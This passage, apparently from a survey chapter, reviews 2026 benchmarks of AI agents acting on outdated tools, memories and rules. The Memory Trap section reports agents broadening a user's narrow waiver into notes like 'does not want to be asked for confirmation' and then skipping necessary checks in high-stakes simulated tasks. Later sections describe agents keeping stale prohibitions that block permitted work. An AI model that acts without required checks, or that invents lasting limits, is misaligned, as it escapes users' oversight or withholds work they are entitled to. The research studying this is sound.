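Agents can notice a change more easily if the old call returns something unexpected. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, which they had to learn by trying them. Seven of the names moved to different tools between one task and the next.

Toh and colleagues counted how often agents called a tool by its old name after the tool had moved. Qwen 3.6 27B did so 3.67 times per task, Claude Sonnet 5 2.33 times and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. Some of these calls were unavoidable, because each task needed four tools and each tool had a one-in-four chance of having moved. An agent that sensibly tried the old name first would therefore make about one such call per task. Models that gave up early also made few outdated calls, so a low count doesn't always mean that a model adapted well.

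An agent can quickly find a tool that has moved by seeing which tool is now in its place, then checking where that second tool used to be, and repeating this until it finds the first. Suppose seven colleagues each move to the next desk, and you are looking for Ann. You find Ben at her old desk, so you go to Ben's old desk, where you find Carla. If you continue this way, you will reach Ann after at most six more desks beyond her old one. For an agent that knew all the tools beforehand, this method would average 4.25 extra calls per change. The average is below six because sometimes none of the tools the agent needs has moved.

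The models that recovered mostly searched by trial and error instead, which made inefficient use of the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered in 90% of episodes and Sonnet 5 in all of them. In its successful runs, Gemini needed about 72 extra calls over four changes, or 18 per change, partly because it had used only about 21 of the 28 tools in the first task, which left gaps in its map.

Giving agents a written memory of the tools reduced Qwen 3.6 27B's outdated calls from 3.67 to 2.05 per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's outdated calls rose from 2.38 to 2.76, which Toh and colleagues attribute to old memory entries that the agent failed to update.

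Experience can go out of date within a single task. In *STT-Arena*, by Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026), the price of a flight might change while an agent was choosing the cheapest one. Acting on the earlier state was among the agents' three most common kinds of error, and the best model completed only about 35% of the tasks. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights on examples from which they had removed such errors, and then with reinforcement learning. This model completed 27% of the tasks, about the same as GLM-5.1, a far larger model.

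### Old memories beside new ones

An agent may have new evidence in its memory and still act on old evidence. For *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day, then months later mentions having broken a leg. The researchers then asked the agent whether the user still cycled, requested a bicycle maintenance plan that assumed the user did, or asked for help planning the week's commute.

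Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the ordinary models, with 55.2% correct overall. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lived, its answers to direct questions reflected the change 92% of the time. But when a request assumed the old fact was still true, its responses challenged that assumption only 30% of the time.

One memory program, LightMem, retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the direct questions, but the answer was still wrong in 56% of those cases. When new remarks came in, the program often found the old entries they affected, but it classified only 3.3% of these entries as needing an update. It then kept the old and new facts together without marking which was current.

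Chao and colleagues wrote a program that compares each new remark with existing memories as it arrives and marks the memories that no longer hold. It also searches related subjects, so a remark about a broken leg can lead it to the entry about cycling. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, the program raised accuracy from 8.7% to 68%. Accuracy remained below 45% on ordinary requests such as the commute plan, where the agent had to apply the change without a hint.

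Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, found a similar pattern with agents that had to act on a revised fact, such as a new refund amount. Agents whose memory replaced the old value when a new one arrived succeeded in 70% to 100% of tasks. Agents whose memory kept both values and searched for the relevant one succeeded in 30% to 95%, depending on the model. Even when the search returned the current value, GPT-4.1-mini acted on it in only 30 of 55 cases. Combining the two designs did worse than replacement alone, because the search brought back the old values.

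### Mistaken rules that come back

Deleting a mistaken rule may not stop an agent from relearning it. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that a shop's search works only with brand names. It types a brand name every time, so its records contain many successful searches with brand names and none without. If someone deletes the rule and the agent later reviews its records for lessons, it may well infer the same rule again.

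Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Their remedy is to keep the records of what happened but not the rules the agent infers from them. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar records, works out advice from them if that seems useful, and discards the advice afterwards.

The experiments used three models in simulated environments for household tasks, online shopping and school science. Averaged over all nine combinations, agents solved 40.6% of new tasks without memory, 53.5% with records alone, 49.3% with records and stored rules, and 59.9% with temporary advice. Adding stored rules to the records therefore lowered the average success rate by 4.2 percentage points. The success of temporary advice is harder to interpret, because that version also learned which kind of advice suited each task. The evidence that errors return through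 the records is only correlational. Temporary advice cannot fully prevent errors from returning this way, because bad advice still affects the actions that go into the records.

Agents also tend to leave out of their notes the conditions under which those notes were true. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell an agent, during a minor coding chore, that it did not need to keep asking for confirmation. Nearly all the agents' notes were broader than the user's words. One read, in part, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In simulated tasks with serious consequences, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without a necessary check in less than 1% of cases when it had no memory, but in 66% to 81% when it had such notes.

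The rate was usually lower when the original conversation replaced the note, though still far above 1%. These notes gave permission, but a prohibition can lose its limits in the same way, as the ban on fusing gems did in *Learn2Play Bench*.

### Prohibitions that outlive their reason

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested whether agents notice that a prohibition is out of date. Each agent inherited six short notes about a business and could check the source records of two before acting. According to one note, a targeted discount had lost customers and was now prohibited. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount tempting. In half the episodes, a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition, but an agent could learn this only by checking that note's source records.

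Six models checked the discount in only about one episode in five when a note prohibited using it, compared with about 70% when the same note contained no prohibition. The prohibition therefore kept agents from using the discount and made them less likely to find out whether the prohibition still applied. When the prohibition was out of date, agents followed it in about three quarters of episodes.

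The agents' errors came mainly from missing evidence, and showing them that evidence almost eliminated the problem. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to show agents the record behind the prohibition, they made the choice that the current record supported in 145 of 150 episodes, compared with 34 of 150 when they chose both checks themselves. Results were similar for ten other models. If the prohibition was still in force, seeing the record left nearly all decisions unchanged.

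Showing the date of the latest record beside each note did not measurably help. A general instruction to give priority to notes that state a limit on an option the agent is considering did help. In a version with three prohibitions, one of them out of date, this instruction raised correct choices from 16 out of 150 to all 150. The instruction might work less well if the outdated prohibition concerned an option the agent had no reason to consider.

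When agents could check four of the six notes, they checked the prohibition in 89% of episodes, so the neglect depends on checks being scarce. Nakayashiki wrote the notes and decided which ones would go out of date, so the experiment does not show how often prohibitions go out of date in real use. If they rarely do, checking other notes instead may be reasonable.

Simply deleting old prohibitions would be a mistake. When Nakayashiki removed a still-valid one from the note, agents did what it had forbidden in more than a fifth of episodes. It is better to record when and why a prohibition arose and what would show that it no longer applies.

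Suppose an agent's export tool fails on Monday 2 March because its server is down. The agent copies the data by hand, which takes ten more calls than exporting, and saves the note "Do not use the export tool". Engineers repair the server on Wednesday night. The extra work is unavoidable until then, but the agent keeps following its note. With five exports to do each day, it makes 27 × 5 × 10 = 1,350 needless calls over the next 27 days. Copying by hand always works, so the agent has no reason to suspect that these calls are needless.

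A date would let the agent tell how old the note is, but not whether such faults last an hour or a year, and Nakayashiki's agents paid little attention to dates. The reason for the failure is more informative. If the note includes "server unavailable", the agent can expect a repair within days. It can also tell that its data did not cause the fault, so it does not need to avoid similar tools on other servers. If the tool had instead overwritten a customer's records, the agent should avoid the tool until someone confirms a repair.

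The note can include a re-test condition, such as "Try the tool on the first export each day. If it works, mark this note as expired." The agent makes one failed call on Tuesday and another on Wednesday. On Thursday the export succeeds and the agent goes back to using the tool, having wasted two calls instead of 1,350. If a failed export could do damage, the condition should specify a safer test, such as checking the server's status page or exporting a test file.

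The re-test condition helps only if the agent follows it. Xu's agents almost entirely ignored an instruction in the system prompt once they had a success to copy, but followed the same instruction when it came with the request. So developers could have their software add the condition to any request that might need the export tool. Or the software could run the test itself every morning and mark the note as expired when the tool works, so the agent wouldn't have to decide to check.
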